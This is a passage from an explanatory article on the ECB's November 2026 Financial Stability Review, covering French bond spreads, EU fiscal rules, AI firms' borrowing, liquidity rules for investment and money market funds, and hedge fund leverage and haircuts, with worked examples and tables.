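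That day the spread over Germany reached 174 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), its widest since November 2011, during the euro area debt crisis, according to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *French debt risk premium reaches euro zone sovereign crisis levels* (2026). The bank Brown Brothers Harriman estimated that the spread had grown by more than 100 basis points since late February and that its 2011 peak was about 190, according to EconoTimes' *BBH Says French Bond Spread Nears Its 2011 High Estimate* (2026). Oil prices and interest rates affected Germany as well, so at least one percentage point of the rise in French yields since February had to do with France itself.

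The French ten-year yield rose 68 basis points over October, according to *Haircuts Are Becoming the Price of Leverage* (2026), an article on a hedge fund trade site. A rise of that size lowers the price of a ten-year bond by about 5%, which is more than a year's interest.

The French part of the sell-off had several causes. The news agency dpa-AFX pointed to the strained budget and to violent protests against planned cuts (*Haushaltssorgen treiben Risikoaufschlag französischer Anleihen auf 15-Jahreshoch*, 2026). Students had been demonstrating since September for more spending on schools, and others had joined them over the cost of living. The government was struggling to pass a budget, and a presidential election was due in 2027. Investors who already worried about the deficit now had reason to doubt that any French government could pass cuts. The Bank of England judged that hedge funds'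 leveraged positions made the swings larger.

By 17 November, the day before the Review, the yield had fallen to 4.88%, according to 每日经济新闻's *欧债收益率多数下跌，法国10年期国债收益率跌8个基点* (2026), about a quarter of a percentage point below its peak. The spread was still about 150 basis points, so most of the extra borrowing cost remained.

The comparison with 2011 is only partly apt. Many investors feared at that time that countries would leave the euro. In late September 2026, the sentix Euro Break-up Index, which is based on a survey of investors, was only 2.4%, though that was before the worst of the sell-off. Giada Giani, an economist at Citi, told Reuters there was a consensus that European institutions are stronger than they were 15 years ago, but saw "re-emerging Euroscepticism" as a constraint on any joint response.

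Since 2022 the ECB has been able to use the Transmission Protection Instrument to buy a country's bonds if the country's borrowing costs rise in a disorderly way that its economic situation does not justify. In deciding whether to buy, the ECB considers whether the government follows the EU's fiscal rules and whether its debt is sustainable. On 18 November the ECB said that France's spreads reflect how investors perceive the risk, according to Bentzien (2026), in *EZB*. If the ECB sees the spreads as a judgement on French finances, it has little reason to buy French bonds. A French government that wants the option of ECB help in a later crisis would do well to consolidate its finances first.

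### Do AI companies compete with governments for money?

Vujčić left open whether AI borrowing makes government debt more expensive. It could, because companies and governments compete for investors' money. For example, an insurer with €1 billion to put into long-term bonds can buy French government bonds or Alphabet's. If Alphabet offers more bonds, France or Alphabet may have to pay a higher rate to attract the insurer's money.

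The hyperscalers' euro bonds are still too few to compete much with government debt for investors' money. They total about €40 billion, while euro area governments had €12.2 trillion of debt securities in mid-2026, according to Eurostat, or roughly 300 times as much. Governments' total debt grew by about €730 billion in a year, and they compete for money mainly with one another. These figures are consistent with Lagarde's finding that AI bonds had so far had no significant effect on governments' borrowing costs.

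An effect on yields is more plausible in the United States, where hyperscalers' bond sales this year equal about a ninth of the federal deficit of roughly $1.8 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. The American market also influences yields elsewhere, because large investors move money between countries. The European Commission attributed the steep rise in long-term yields in the United States and other advanced economies partly to the "large supply of long-term debt issued both by official and private sectors". It did not say how much of this was due to AI companies.

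Bond sales may also be too narrow a measure. If a technology company stops buying back its own shares and builds data centres with the cash, its former shareholders have less money to put into bonds. Total investment therefore matters more than the debt-financed part. Vujčić expected leading American technology companies to invest $5.5 trillion by 2030. Nobody has yet separated the effect of this investment on yields from the effects of inflation, central bank policy and government borrowing, which all pushed yields in the same direction in 2026.

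AI could also help governments by raising growth, which is g in the debt formula. If AI raised both r and g by one percentage point, debt ratios would hardly change. But interest rates spread across borders more easily than productivity does, so Europe could end up paying the higher rates that come with an American investment boom without getting much of the growth. Demand for components used in AI and electrification has already helped European exports recover this year, though, Xinhua reported.

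Competition from AI companies cannot explain France's troubles in October, because it would have raised German and French yields together. France's yield rose much further than Germany's.

### What the EU's fiscal rules require

The EU treaties set limits of 3% of GDP for deficits and 60% for debt. A country that runs a 3% deficit every year will keep its debt near 60% of GDP only if nominal GDP grows by about 5% a year, which was a reasonable hope when governments agreed on the limits in the early 1990s. With nominal growth of 2.5%, its debt would eventually settle at about 123% of GDP. France could therefore meet the deficit limit and still have about as much debt relative to GDP as it does now.

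Since a 2024 reform, the EU's fiscal rules have worked mainly by limiting the growth of government spending. Each country agrees with the EU on a path for the growth of its net expenditure over four years, or up to seven if it promises reforms and investment. Net expenditure excludes interest, EU-funded spending and the part of unemployment benefits that rises in a recession. A government may exceed its path if it raises taxes to cover the difference. Countries with debt above 90% of GDP must also plan to reduce their debt ratio by an average of one percentage point a year. For a country with an excessive deficit, such as France, that requirement applies only once the deficit is back within the limit.

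Under a national escape clause, a country can exceed its spending path by up to 1.5% of GDP a year between 2025 and 2028 to pay for higher defence spending. Germany used the clause, but France and Italy initially did not, perhaps because the exemption does not lower their borrowing costs. Borrowing for defence still counts towards the debt ratio.

On 24 November the Commission found the draft 2027 budgets of France and Italy compliant and judged Germany and Finland "at risk of non-compliance", according to The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* (2026). dpa-AFX reported in *EU-Kommission blickt mit Sorge auf deutschen Haushalt* (2026) that the concern in Germany's case was net expenditure.

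Bond investors rank the three countries in almost the reverse order. Germany pays the least to borrow, Italy pays more, and France pays the most. The Commission compares a country's planned spending with its agreed path, while investors consider its total debt and the chance that parliament will pass the plan. A French budget that satisfies the Commission in November can still fail in parliament in December. Even if it passes, France's debt ratio will keep rising for some time.

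Enforcement is weak as well. The EU can fine euro area countries that ignore its recommendations, but it has never fined one for running an excessive deficit. The Brussels Times' *EU warns of fiscal peril as defence spending climbs* (2026) reported that Economy Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis called compliance "imperative" for the framework's credibility. He relies mainly on persuasion to achieve it, much as the ECB does.

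### Should governments cut now?

On the formula alone, delaying consolidation appears to add little to the primary surplus needed later. If the country in the earlier example balances its primary budget for five years instead of running a surplus, its debt rises from 115% to about 121% of GDP. It then needs a primary surplus of 1.2% of GDP to hold the ratio steady, up from 1.1%.

The case for acting early depends on interest rates. If investors lose confidence during those five years and the average rate eventually reaches 5%, the necessary surplus is 2.9% of GDP. The government would have to reach that surplus while borrowing was expensive, and probably in a weak economy. Consolidation is partly insurance against that outcome, and France's experience in October suggests that confidence can weaken within weeks. Consolidation would also leave more room to borrow in the next recession or energy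 crisis.

Spending cuts can lower the debt ratio even when they slow growth, though the usual objection is that slower growth defeats their purpose. Suppose a government with debt of 115% of GDP cuts spending by 1% of GDP, and GDP falls by the same amount. The government also loses tax revenue, so it saves only about half of what it cut. Its debt is slightly smaller at the end of the year, but GDP has shrunk by a larger percentage, so the ratio rises to about 115.6%. The savings recur each year and bring the ratio down to about 114.6% by the third year, even if GDP never recovers. In this example, the cuts reduce the ratio slowly and the economy loses a lot of output.

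How much budget cuts slow growth depends partly on whether the central bank can offset them. Olivier Blanchard and Daniel Leigh of the International Monetary Fund found in 2013 that forecasters had underestimated the damage from European budget cuts early in the debt crisis, when interest rates were already near zero and central banks could do little to offset the cuts. Today the ECB is worried about inflation. If governments spend less, prices should rise more slowly and the ECB can keep rates lower than it otherwise would, offsetting part of the damage. Still, the Commission expects the euro area to grow by only 1.2% next year, so large cuts in several countries at once could push it close to recession.

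Another objection is that Europe needs to spend more on defence, energy and technology. The ECB accepts much of this. In its November 2025 report, it called higher defence spending "necessary" even as it listed the cost as a strain on public finances, Investment Executive reported. Governments can still consolidate while spending more in these areas, but they have to raise taxes or cut something else, most likely pensions, health care or subsidies. Cutting investment to meet a deficit target may improve this year's accounts but worsen the debt ratio later, because a good power grid or railway can raise growth for decades. Yet investment is often the easiest thing to cut, because people don't yet depend on projects that haven't been built.

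The ECB's own policy also adds to the interest costs it warns about. If it raises rates by a quarter of a point and yields on new bonds rise by the same amount, euro area governments will eventually pay about €36 billion more a year on their present debt. If an eighth of that debt falls due each year, the extra cost in the first year is only about €4.5 billion. The ECB can reply that its task is to keep inflation low, and that lenders would demand even higher yields if they thought it had given up. That is a good defence of its rate rises, but governments would still have to find more money for interest while the ECB asks them to cut their deficits.

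The ECB's foreword treats consolidation as a general need, but the figures support different advice for different countries. France has a strong case for starting now, with spending cuts or tax rises spread over several years, because its debt is rising and investors already demand higher interest from it than from Italy. Italy mainly needs to keep its public finances from worsening. Germany has the most room to borrow, and if it borrows for defence and investment while France consolidates, German demand could soften the effect of French consolidation on the rest of the euro area.

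## Investment funds and money market funds

If AI shares fall, a rush of withdrawals could add to the losses of people who own them through funds. To limit this damage, Vujčić asked for better-matched withdrawal terms for open-ended funds and larger buffers for money market funds that are "more usable in times of stress", as Morningstar quoted him.

### Why it pays to leave early

Suppose a fund has 100 units worth €1 each. It holds €10 in cash and €90 in corporate bonds, which would fetch 10% less than their normal price if the fund had to sell them quickly. Investors redeem 20 units for €20. The fund pays €10 from its cash and has to sell bonds that it valued at €11.11 to raise the other €10.

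The fund now has bonds worth €78.89 and 80 units, so each unit is worth 98.6 cents. The investors who stayed have lost about 1.4%, although they did nothing and the remaining bonds are as good as before. Those who left lost nothing, because the fund worked out their price before it made the sale.

The loss grows quickly as more investors leave. Those who stay lose 5.6% if 40 units are redeemed at full value and 13.9% if 60 are. The fund can raise at most €91, so the holders of the last nine units could get nothing. An investor who expects many others to leave therefore has good reason to leave first, even if the bonds are sound. Leaving costs little if the others stay, since the investor can usually buy back in later.

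Real investors seem to respond to this incentive. Qi Chen, Itay Goldstein and Wei Jiang found in 2010 that investors withdrew more money from American share funds after poor results if the funds held shares that were hard to sell. The pattern was weaker in funds owned mainly by large institutions, which would bear much of the cost of their own withdrawals.

Forced sales also affect other funds that own the same bonds, which have to value them at the lower market price. Investors in those funds may then withdraw too, which lowers prices further. Baena, Sydow and Wiersema (2026) described this loop in *Assessing the macroprudential impact of liquidity management tools for investment funds*.

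The size of the problem depends on what the fund owns. Shares in the largest technology companies are among the easiest assets to sell. In the example, if a hurried sale cost 0.1% instead of 10%, the investors who stayed would lose only about 0.01%. A fund that holds Nvidia and Microsoft shares can lose its investors a lot of money, but it has almost no liquidity mismatch. The ECB's request therefore matters more if a fall in AI shares spreads to corporate bonds or to the private loans that finance some data centres.

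### How different withdrawal terms change the result

Funds can reduce the advantage of leaving early in several ways. A notice period makes investors wait, which gives the manager time to find buyers for the fund's assets. A withdrawal limit, or gate, caps how much investors can withdraw in a day or a quarter. With swing pricing, the fund lowers the price it pays on days of heavy withdrawals, so that the investors who leave bear the cost of selling assets. The table applies each of these to the same fund and the same 20 units.

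| Terms | What the leavers get | Loss for those who stay |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate withdrawal | €1 per unit | 1.4% |
| Notice period that cuts the cost of the sale from 10% to 2% | The unit price when the notice ends | 0.3% |
| Limit of 10 units a month | €1 each for 10 units, while the other 10 wait | None in the first month |
| Swing pricing | 95 cents per unit | None |

The price of 95 cents per unit is set so that the remaining 80 units are still backed by €80 of assets. The leavers receive €19. The fund pays €10 of this from its cash and raises the other €9 by selling bonds worth €10. That leaves €80 of bonds but no cash for the next withdrawal. If the fund paid the leavers 91 cents per unit instead, it could use a fifth of its cash and sell a fifth of its bonds, leaving €8 in cash for the remaining 80 units.

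Swing pricing is attractive because it lets investors leave a fund whenever they like, provided they pay the cost of their withdrawal. A study of British corporate bond funds by Dunhong Jin and colleagues (2022) found that it reduced withdrawals in stressed markets. Ulf Lewrick and Jochen Schanz (2017) compared funds in Luxembourg with American ones and found that swing pricing had only a limited effect in stressed periods, and that funds using it may hold less cash. Swing pricing also requires the manager to know what selling the fund's assets will cost. In a market with few buyers, a charge of 2% may be far too small, and an investor who suspects this still has a reason to leave.

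Notice periods don't depend on such an estimate, and they make departing investors share any fall in prices while they wait. Since 2013, Germany has required 12 months' notice to withdraw new investments from open-ended property funds, after several of these funds had to stop withdrawals in the years following the 2008 crisis. The disadvantage is that investors who need their money sooner can't get it. Investors may also give notice at the first sign of trouble, which would start the rush to withdraw earlier.

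Withdrawal limits, which American private credit funds tested this year, have a similar weakness. Many of these funds had promised to pay out only a small part of their assets each quarter, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026) reports that requests often exceeded these limits. If a fund limits withdrawals to 5% and investors ask for 15%, someone who wants €30,000 gets €10,000 and has to ask again next quarter. An investor who foresees this may ask for three times as much as they need. Still, the limits worked as the funds had said they would, and the funds did not have to sell enough loans to meet every request at once.

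### What happened to funds in March 2020 and afterwards

The best-known test came when the pandemic reached Europe and the United States. Antonio Falato, Itay Goldstein and Ali Hortaçsu (2021) found that the average American corporate bond fund lost about 10% of its assets to withdrawals between February and March 2020. The figure was only about 2% during the "taper tantrum" of 2013, when investors feared that the Fed would buy fewer bonds. Funds with less liquid holdings suffered more.

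Around 140 European funds suspended withdrawals between March and May 2020, either because so many investors were leaving or because managers could no longer value their assets. That is a small share of Europe's tens of thousands of funds. But suspension is a last resort, so the number leaves out funds that met withdrawals by selling assets at poor prices.

American mutual funds sold more than $200 billion of US government bonds in the first quarter of 2020 because they were easier to sell than corporate bonds. Government bond prices, which normally rise in a panic, fell for several days in March. When funds hold little cash, trouble in corporate debt can therefore spread to the market for government debt, which the ECB is also worried about.

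Central banks ended the panic. The ECB announced €750 billion of bond purchases on 18 March 2020, and five days later the Fed said it would buy corporate bonds for the first time. Money began to return to American bond funds well before the Fed had bought any corporate bonds. Nobody can know how many more funds would have suspended withdrawals without this help. The episode is therefore hard to use as evidence for either side, because most funds survived, but only with public support they had not paid for.

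Later episodes were milder. In April 2025, after the United States announced large tariffs, withdrawals from high-yield bond funds exceeded the funds' average cash holdings, according to the ECB. Some funds may have had to sell bonds in a falling market. After the war with Iran began in February 2026, high-yield funds again lost the most to withdrawals, but up to May the outflows from share and corporate bond funds were fairly small.

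ECB economists also estimated that in the six months after an especially severe geopolitical shock, share funds lose on average 3.6% of their assets to withdrawals and corporate bond funds lose 4.3%. Managers can normally sell that much over six months without difficulty, but a much larger outflow, or the same outflow in a week, would be dangerous.

### How much cash euro area funds hold

Euro area funds hold a smaller share of their assets in cash than they did before the market panic at the start of the pandemic. Between early 2020 and early 2026, the share fell from slightly less than 6% to about 4% for bond funds and from about 4% to about 2% for equity funds. The ECB also found a general decline in other assets that funds can sell quickly, so managers do not appear to have replaced the cash with those.

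How much this matters depends on how many investors leave. If investors redeemed 5% of the units in the earlier example, a fund with 6% in cash would not have to sell anything. A fund with 4% would have to sell a few bonds, and the remaining investors would lose about 0.1%. If investors redeemed 20%, the remaining investors would lose 1.9% with the larger cash holding and 2.2% with the smaller one. A few extra percentage points of cash help in an ordinary bad month but do little in a run, when the terms of withdrawal matter much more.

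Low cash is more of a worry because funds own similar assets. Investment funds hold more shares, and more American shares, than any other group of investors in the euro area. Over the past decade, euro area investors as a whole doubled their holdings of shares and quadrupled their holdings of American ones, partly because prices rose. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2025* (2025) had already warned that disappointing AI profits would probably cause losses for non-banks because their American holdings were large and concentrated.

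A weaker dollar could add to such losses. The dollar's fall in 2025 took about €150 billion off the value of euro area non-banks' American shares, although rising share prices made up for this. In an AI sell-off, share prices and the dollar could fall together. A European investor whose American shares fell by 20% while the dollar fell by 10% against the euro would be down 28% in euros. Funds that hedge against currency losses with derivatives avoid the currency loss, but they may have to find cash for margin payments when the dollar rises.

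### What EU law requires of open-ended funds

The EU revised its two main fund directives in 2024 and gave member states until 16 April 2026 to apply most of the changes. Managers of open-ended funds must now choose at least two liquidity tools in advance from a common list that includes withdrawal limits, longer notice periods, swing pricing and fees for investors who withdraw. A money market fund needs only one. Existing funds have until April 2027 to meet the detailed standards. In exceptional circumstances, a fund can also suspend withdrawals or set apart assets that it cannot sell.

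The manager usually decides when to use these tools. A national authority can order a suspension if investors or financial stability are at risk, but by then the fund is already in trouble. The new rules also leave managers considerable freedom to set normal withdrawal terms, and many bond funds still let investors withdraw daily.

In 2023 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, proposed tying a fund's withdrawal terms more closely to how easily its assets can be sold. A fund with mostly liquid assets could continue to offer daily withdrawals. A fund with less liquid assets could do so only if departing investors paid the cost of their withdrawals. If 30% or more of the assets were illiquid, the fund should allow withdrawals less often than daily or require long notice. The ECB wrote in May that the EU had more work to do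 on classifying funds in this way.

Vujčić's request would move funds towards the FSB's approach. The Eurosystem's proposed tool against liquidity mismatch would also let authorities act before a crisis, for example by "specifying longer notice periods for particular cohorts of funds". The model is an existing power to limit the leverage of alternative funds. (How such powers should be shared between national and EU authorities is a separate dispute.)

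Ireland has shown how this could work for one type of fund. In 2022 its central bank said that Irish property funds should generally take at least 12 months to pay investors who want to leave, including the notice period and settlement time. It judged the funds as a group because together they owned a large part of the country's commercial property, although a single fund could have argued that it was too small to matter.

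For private credit, the ECB went further and questioned whether open-ended funds suit such loans at all. About 79% of euro area private credit funds were closed-ended at the end of 2024, so their investors cannot withdraw money on request. The rest need longer notice periods or fewer withdrawal dates. The ECB suggested that the EU might have to reconsider recent rule changes that allow open-ended private credit funds. Since these funds are still small in Europe, changing their terms would be easier now than after savers have invested heavily in them.

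### Why a money market fund may not use its buffer

A company might keep €50 million in a money market fund to pay wages at the end of the month, because the money earns more there than in many current accounts. The company cannot wait even a few days for the money, so it may withdraw it at the first sign of a problem.

Money market funds must keep part of their assets in very liquid form to prepare for withdrawals. Daily liquid assets, such as bank deposits and debt about to fall due, are those a fund can turn into cash within one working day. Weekly liquid assets allow five working days. Under the 2017 EU regulation, funds that aim to keep a stable price must hold at least 10% in daily and 30% in weekly liquid assets. For funds with a variable price, the minimums are 7.5% and 15%.

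The manager of a stable-price fund has good reason not to use its liquid assets. If the fund's weekly liquid assets fall below 30% and more than 10% of its money leaves in a single day, its board must consider charging a fee, limiting withdrawals or suspending them. If weekly liquid assets fall below 10%, the fund must charge a fee or suspend withdrawals. The fund publishes its figures at least once a week, so investors can see how close it is to these thresholds and have a strong reason to leave before it reaches them.

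The economist Charles Goodhart used to compare this kind of rule to a town's requirement that one taxi always be at the station. A traveller who arrives late at night can't hire the last taxi, because that would leave none there.

American funds ran into this problem in March 2020. US rules then allowed a fund to charge fees or block withdrawals once its weekly liquid assets fell below 30%. Over two weeks, large investors withdrew about $100 billion from prime funds, which lend to banks and companies as well as the government. That was 30% of the assets of the publicly offered funds for institutions. Lei Li and colleagues (2021) found that investors withdrew money faster from funds closer to the threshold. Only one of these funds fell below it. The others protected their liquid assets by selling longer-term debt, which had hardly any buyers.

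The Fed then lent more than $50 billion to banks so they could buy assets from the funds. In the euro area, investors withdrew almost 8% of the money in money market funds in the week to 20 March. The ECB's new purchases included short-term company debt but not the bank debt that made up much of the funds' holdings. Even so, no EU money market fund charged a fee on withdrawals, limited them or suspended them.

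A stable price gives investors another reason to withdraw quickly. Some EU funds can keep paying exactly €1 per unit as long as the assets behind each unit are worth within 0.2% of that. Suppose a fund's assets are worth 99.85 cents per unit and 30% of the investors leave with €1 for each unit. The assets behind each remaining unit are now worth only 99.79 cents. That is more than 0.2% below €1, so the fund must give up its stable price, although its assets have not lost any more value.

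### Larger buffers or more usable ones?

The usual remedy is "delinking", which ends the link between a fund's level of liquid assets and its duty to consider fees or limits. The fund could then use its buffer without falling below a threshold that frightens investors. The FSB included this among its proposals for money market funds in 2021, and ESMA and the European Systemic Risk Board recommended it for the EU in 2022. The ECB noted in May that the EU had not yet fully implemented the FSB's proposals.

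The US securities regulator already removed the link in 2023 and raised the minimums to 25% in daily and 50% in weekly liquid assets. It also required institutional prime funds to charge a fee when investors withdraw more than 5% of the fund's money in a day, unless the cost to the fund is negligible.

Britain has been moving in the same direction, though less far. It inherited the EU rules when it left the bloc. In 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed that all money market funds hold at least 15% of their assets in daily liquid assets and 50% in weekly liquid assets. It also proposed delinking, to make the buffers of stable-price funds easier to use, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA update on UK MMRF reforms* (2026) explained. In May 2026 the government announced it would replace the inherited regulation, and on 8 June the FCA published a softer version of its plan.

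Under the FCA's new plan, the existing weekly minimums would stay in place, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA update on reforms to the Money Market Fund regime* (2026). The daily minimums would not change either. Funds would also have to hold enough liquidity to withstand market stress. To meet that test, the FCA expects stable-price funds to hold at least 40% in weekly liquid assets and variable-price funds at least 20%. A fund could go below these levels to pay investors, or for reasons outside its control, but only "very rarely", the Miami Herald reported. It could not do so regularly at the end of a quarter, according to Traders Union's *FCA outlines revised money market fund rules for UK liquidity resilience*.

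A fund can use the part of its buffer between the expected level and the minimum. The next table shows how much of a fund's money investors could withdraw before its weekly liquid assets fell to the current European minimum. It assumes that the fund pays all withdrawals from these assets and that none of its other holdings mature in the meantime.

| Starting level of weekly liquid assets | Withdrawals the fund could meet before reaching the minimum |
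|---|---|
| Stable price, 35% | 7% of its assets |
| Stable price, 40% (UK plan of 2026) | 14% |
| Stable price, 50% (UK proposal of 2023) | 29% |
| Variable price, 20% (UK plan of 2026) | 6% |
| Variable price, 50% (UK proposal of 2023) | 41% |

A stable-price fund that met the new British expectation could have paid out the 8% that left euro area funds in the worst week of March 2020 without falling to the minimum. A variable-price fund could almost have done the same. Neither could have met withdrawals of 30%, as in the United States, although over two weeks some of its other holdings would have matured and produced more cash. Funds that met the original proposal would have come close to covering even the US withdrawals.

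The ECB did not give a figure in November. Adopting the British levels in the EU would improve stable-price funds, but only if supervisors let funds fall below them in a crisis. If investors came to see a drop below 40% as a sign of danger, the extra liquidity would be as hard to use as the old buffer. Vujčić's remarks on making buffers usable therefore matter at least as much as his request for larger ones.

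### The fund industry's objections

The European Fund and Asset Management Association, the industry's trade body, has opposed new macroprudential powers over funds. In a 2024 European Commission consultation, it argued that existing tools are sufficient if managers and supervisors use them properly. The industry can point out that no EU money market fund had to block withdrawals in March 2020. In May, the Commission assessed the current regulation favourably, which supports the industry's view.

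The ECB responds that the tools have not solved the problem so far. Many European funds could already use swing pricing or limits in 2020, and they have since reduced their cash. The industry can fairly reply that the duty to choose two tools is only a few months old and has not yet been through a crisis. But waiting for a crisis to find out whether it works would be costly. A sensible compromise would be for supervisors to test now whether funds' chosen tools could cope with withdrawals on the scale of 2020.

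Managers also object that larger buffers reduce returns, but the reduction is usually small. If a bond fund holds two percentage points more cash and cash earns two points less than bonds, investors lose about 0.04% a year, or €4 on €10,000. For a money market fund that moves 10% of its assets into debt paying 0.2 points less, the cost is 0.02% a year. Even that matters for money market funds, because they compete over very small differences in yield. Some of their customers would move to bank deposits, or to funds in countries with looser rules.

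Banks and companies could also be worse off, because they sell money market funds debt that runs for several months. If the funds have to buy more debt that falls due within a week, these borrowers may have to pay more for longer loans or renew their borrowing more often. A rule that makes the funds safer could therefore make banks' funding less stable. Funds can limit this effect by holding more short-term government debt instead, which is plentiful.

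The objection that managers know their funds best is partly right. A manager knows who the investors are and how they have behaved. An authority that sets one notice period for a whole group of funds will treat some unfairly. According to the ECB's figures, funds owned mainly by households had smaller outflows in recent shocks than other funds. A fund with thousands of small savers may be able to offer daily withdrawals safely, while one with the same bonds but only three large investors may not.

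But no manager can know what all the others will sell on the same day. Competition also discourages caution, because a manager who requires a month's notice for withdrawals may lose customers to a rival who offers them daily, even if both own the same hard-to-sell bonds. A common rule would remove that disadvantage. Authorities therefore have good reason to set minimum terms for the least liquid funds and leave managers free to decide the rest.

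## Hedge funds: leverage limits, margins and haircuts

An ordinary investment fund gets into trouble when its investors want to withdraw their money. Hedge funds can usually make their investors wait for weeks or months, but many of them depend on loans that fall due within days. Vujčić therefore wanted authorities to consider limits on hedge funds' leverage, and minimum margins or haircuts on securities financing, which means repo and similar loans backed by securities. According to Jakubowski, Vujčić's reason was that leveraged trading in government bonds and repo could amplify financial instability.

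### How a haircut limits borrowing

With a haircut of h, one euro of a hedge fund's own money supports at most 1/h euros of bonds, so a haircut of zero sets no limit. The BIS, an international bank owned by central banks, gives the example of a 0.5% haircut, which lets a borrower hold assets worth 200 times its own money.

Losses grow in the same proportion. Suppose a fund buys a bond worth €100 with €2 of its own and €98 borrowed from a dealer, usually a bank. If the bond falls by 1%, to €99, the fund still owes €98 and has lost half its money. The remaining €1 supports only €50 of bonds, so the fund has to sell €49 of them or find fresh cash. The table shows the effect of the same 1% fall on funds that had borrowed as much as the haircut allowed.

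| Haircut | Most bonds per €1 of the fund's money | Share of its money lost | Share of its bonds it must then sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | €200 | All, and the lender is €1 short | All |
| 2% | €50 | 50% | 49% |
| 4% | €25 | 25% | 24% |
| 5% | €20 | 20% | 19% |

These sales can lower the price again and force more sales. The US Treasury's Office of Financial Research (OFR, 2026) described this loop for American government bonds. A lender can start the same loop by raising the haircut. An increase from 2% to 4% halves the amount of bonds a fund can hold with the same capital, even if their price has not moved.

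A minimum haircut could restrict hedge funds even though few borrow the maximum it allows. In May the ECB put hedge funds' leverage in one popular trade at roughly 25 times their capital, according to Hedgeweek's *ECB flags hedge fund leverage as potential threat*. At that level, a fund has €4 of its own for every €100 of bonds. A minimum haircut of 2% would allow leverage of 50 times, but it would tie up €2 of that €4. The fund also needs money for margin on its derivatives and a reserve for losses, so it would probably have to hold fewer bonds.

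### Betting on the gap between two prices

The popular trade is the cash-futures basis trade. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Bond futures often cost slightly more than they should, given the price of the bond.

Suppose a bond costs €100 today, a futures contract sets a price of €101.20 for it in three months, and borrowing €100 until then costs €1. Ignoring the interest the bond pays, a fund that buys the bond with borrowed money and sells the future earns 20 cents whatever happens to bond prices, because it has fixed its selling price. That is a poor return on €100, but if the fund puts up only €4 of its own money, it earns 5% in three months.

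The danger is that the gap widens before it closes. In a panic, investors may sell bonds to raise cash, and the bond may fall by €3 while the future falls by only €2. The fund has then lost €1, a quarter of its own money. It would still make its profit if it could wait to deliver the bond for €101.20, but the lender wants more security at once. A fund that cannot provide it has to sell the bond and buy back the future, which widens the gap for every other fund in the same trade. Peck (2026) recalled in *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks* that hedge funds' retreat from such trades in the US Treasury market contributed to the turmoil of March 2020, which ended in a rescue by the Fed.

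A bet on French bonds against German ones is riskier, because no delivery date brings the two prices together. Suppose a fund owns ten-year French bonds, has sold German futures, and has positions worth ten times its own money. If the spread widens by a quarter of a percentage point, the position loses about 2% and the fund loses about a fifth of its money. The spread widened by more than a percentage point between late February and October 2026. Several of the most crowded hedge fund trades in European interest rates lost money this year because spreads widened when the funds expected them to narrow, according to *Haircuts Are Becoming the Price of Leverage*.

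### What each tool would reach

Of the tools on Vujčić's list, a leverage limit applies to a whole fund, while margins and haircuts apply to individual trades or to a client's trades with one dealer.

| Tool | Who has to comply | What it misses | How a fund could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage limit | The fund's manager | Funds run from outside the EU | Move the manager abroad, or use derivatives that the chosen measure undercounts |
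| Minimum margin | Clearing houses, dealers and their clients | Repo outside a clearing house, unless the rule includes it | Trade through a market with lower margins |
| Minimum haircut | The lender, and through it any borrower | Leverage from derivatives | Borrow from a lender outside the rule, or replace the repo with a swap |

In the swap mentioned in the table, the dealer buys the bond and passes its gains and losses on to the fund for a fee. The fund bears the same risk as before without borrowing in the repo market. A minimum haircut would therefore need a matching margin on swaps.

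A leverage limit requires an agreed measure of leverage. The fund in the basis trade has €4 of its own money, owns €100 of bonds and has sold about €100 of futures. Its leverage is 25 times if the authority counts only the bonds, about 50 times if it adds the futures, and close to zero if it subtracts them. Adding the futures makes a fairly careful trade look reckless, while subtracting them leaves out the risk that the gap between bond and futures prices widens.

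Bochmann, Dieckelmann and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Systemic risks in linkages between banks and the non-bank financial sector* that hedge funds borrowing from euro area banks are mainly based outside the euro area. An EU leverage limit would miss most of these funds. A minimum haircut would cover more of the funds that trade euro area bonds, because it would reach a New York fund, for example, through the bank that lends to it.

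### Hedge funds' place in government bond markets

Hedge funds now hold nearly $13 trillion of assets, twice as much as in 2020, according to the International Monetary Fund's October report, which drew on data for more than 25,000 funds in 78 countries. Peck calculated from the IMF's figures that $7.7 trillion of this is borrowed. That leaves about $4.9 trillion of the funds' own money, so their assets are about 2.6 times that amount. Including the face value of derivatives, their positions total $42.2 trillion, almost nine times their own money, though many of those positions offset one another.

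Average leverage of 2.6 times is modest next to the 25 times of the basis trade. A limit of, say, ten times would not affect most hedge funds. The danger comes from a few strategies, which have grown mainly in government bonds. Hedge funds doubled their holdings of government debt in three years, with about two-thirds of the increase in US Treasuries. Their share of the Treasury market rose from about 4% in 2022 to 9% in 2025.

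Hedge funds accounted for 56% of trading volume in euro area government bonds in 2023, up from 26% in 2018, according to figures from the trading platform Tradeweb reported in Finadium's *ECB blog*. These figures measure trading, so a fund that buys and sells the same bond every day counts for far more than a pension fund that holds it for ten years. They are still some indication of who sets prices on a given day.

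The Review covers the subject in a separate box, Schmidt's *The footprint of hedge funds in euro area sovereign bond markets* (2026). The ECB acknowledged that hedge funds help absorb new government debt and make bonds easier to trade, according to Hedgeweek's *ECB warns hedge funds could amplify European sovereign debt volatility*. But it worried that they could unwind their positions quickly and push yields up sharply even if a country's finances had not really changed. Vujčić added that five large firms account for a substantial share of the trading. If two of them reach their loss limits in the same week, the market loses a good part of its buyers.

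O'Donnell and Tamburrini found in *Central clearing and the growing presence of non-bank financial intermediation* that most of the growth in non-banks' use of euro area government repo has taken place outside clearing houses. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade, guarantees it, and collects margin from both under common rules. In trades outside clearing houses, the fund and its dealer agree on the haircut between themselves.

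### What hedge funds did in the French sell-off

The October 2026 sell-off is the most recent test of the ECB's argument. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, concluded that hedge funds had added to the rise in French yields by cutting their leveraged positions. It based this on market intelligence, largely conversations with traders, and did not estimate how much of the rise the funds had caused. It also attributed the rise to fiscal and political uncertainty in France.

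Losses on French bonds led some managers to reduce positions elsewhere, including in gilts (British government bonds), according to Hedgeweek's *BoE targets hedge fund leverage with proposed gilt repo reforms*. Regulators particularly fear this kind of spillover because a fund that has to raise cash sells whatever it can, which can push up yields even in a country with no fiscal news of its own.

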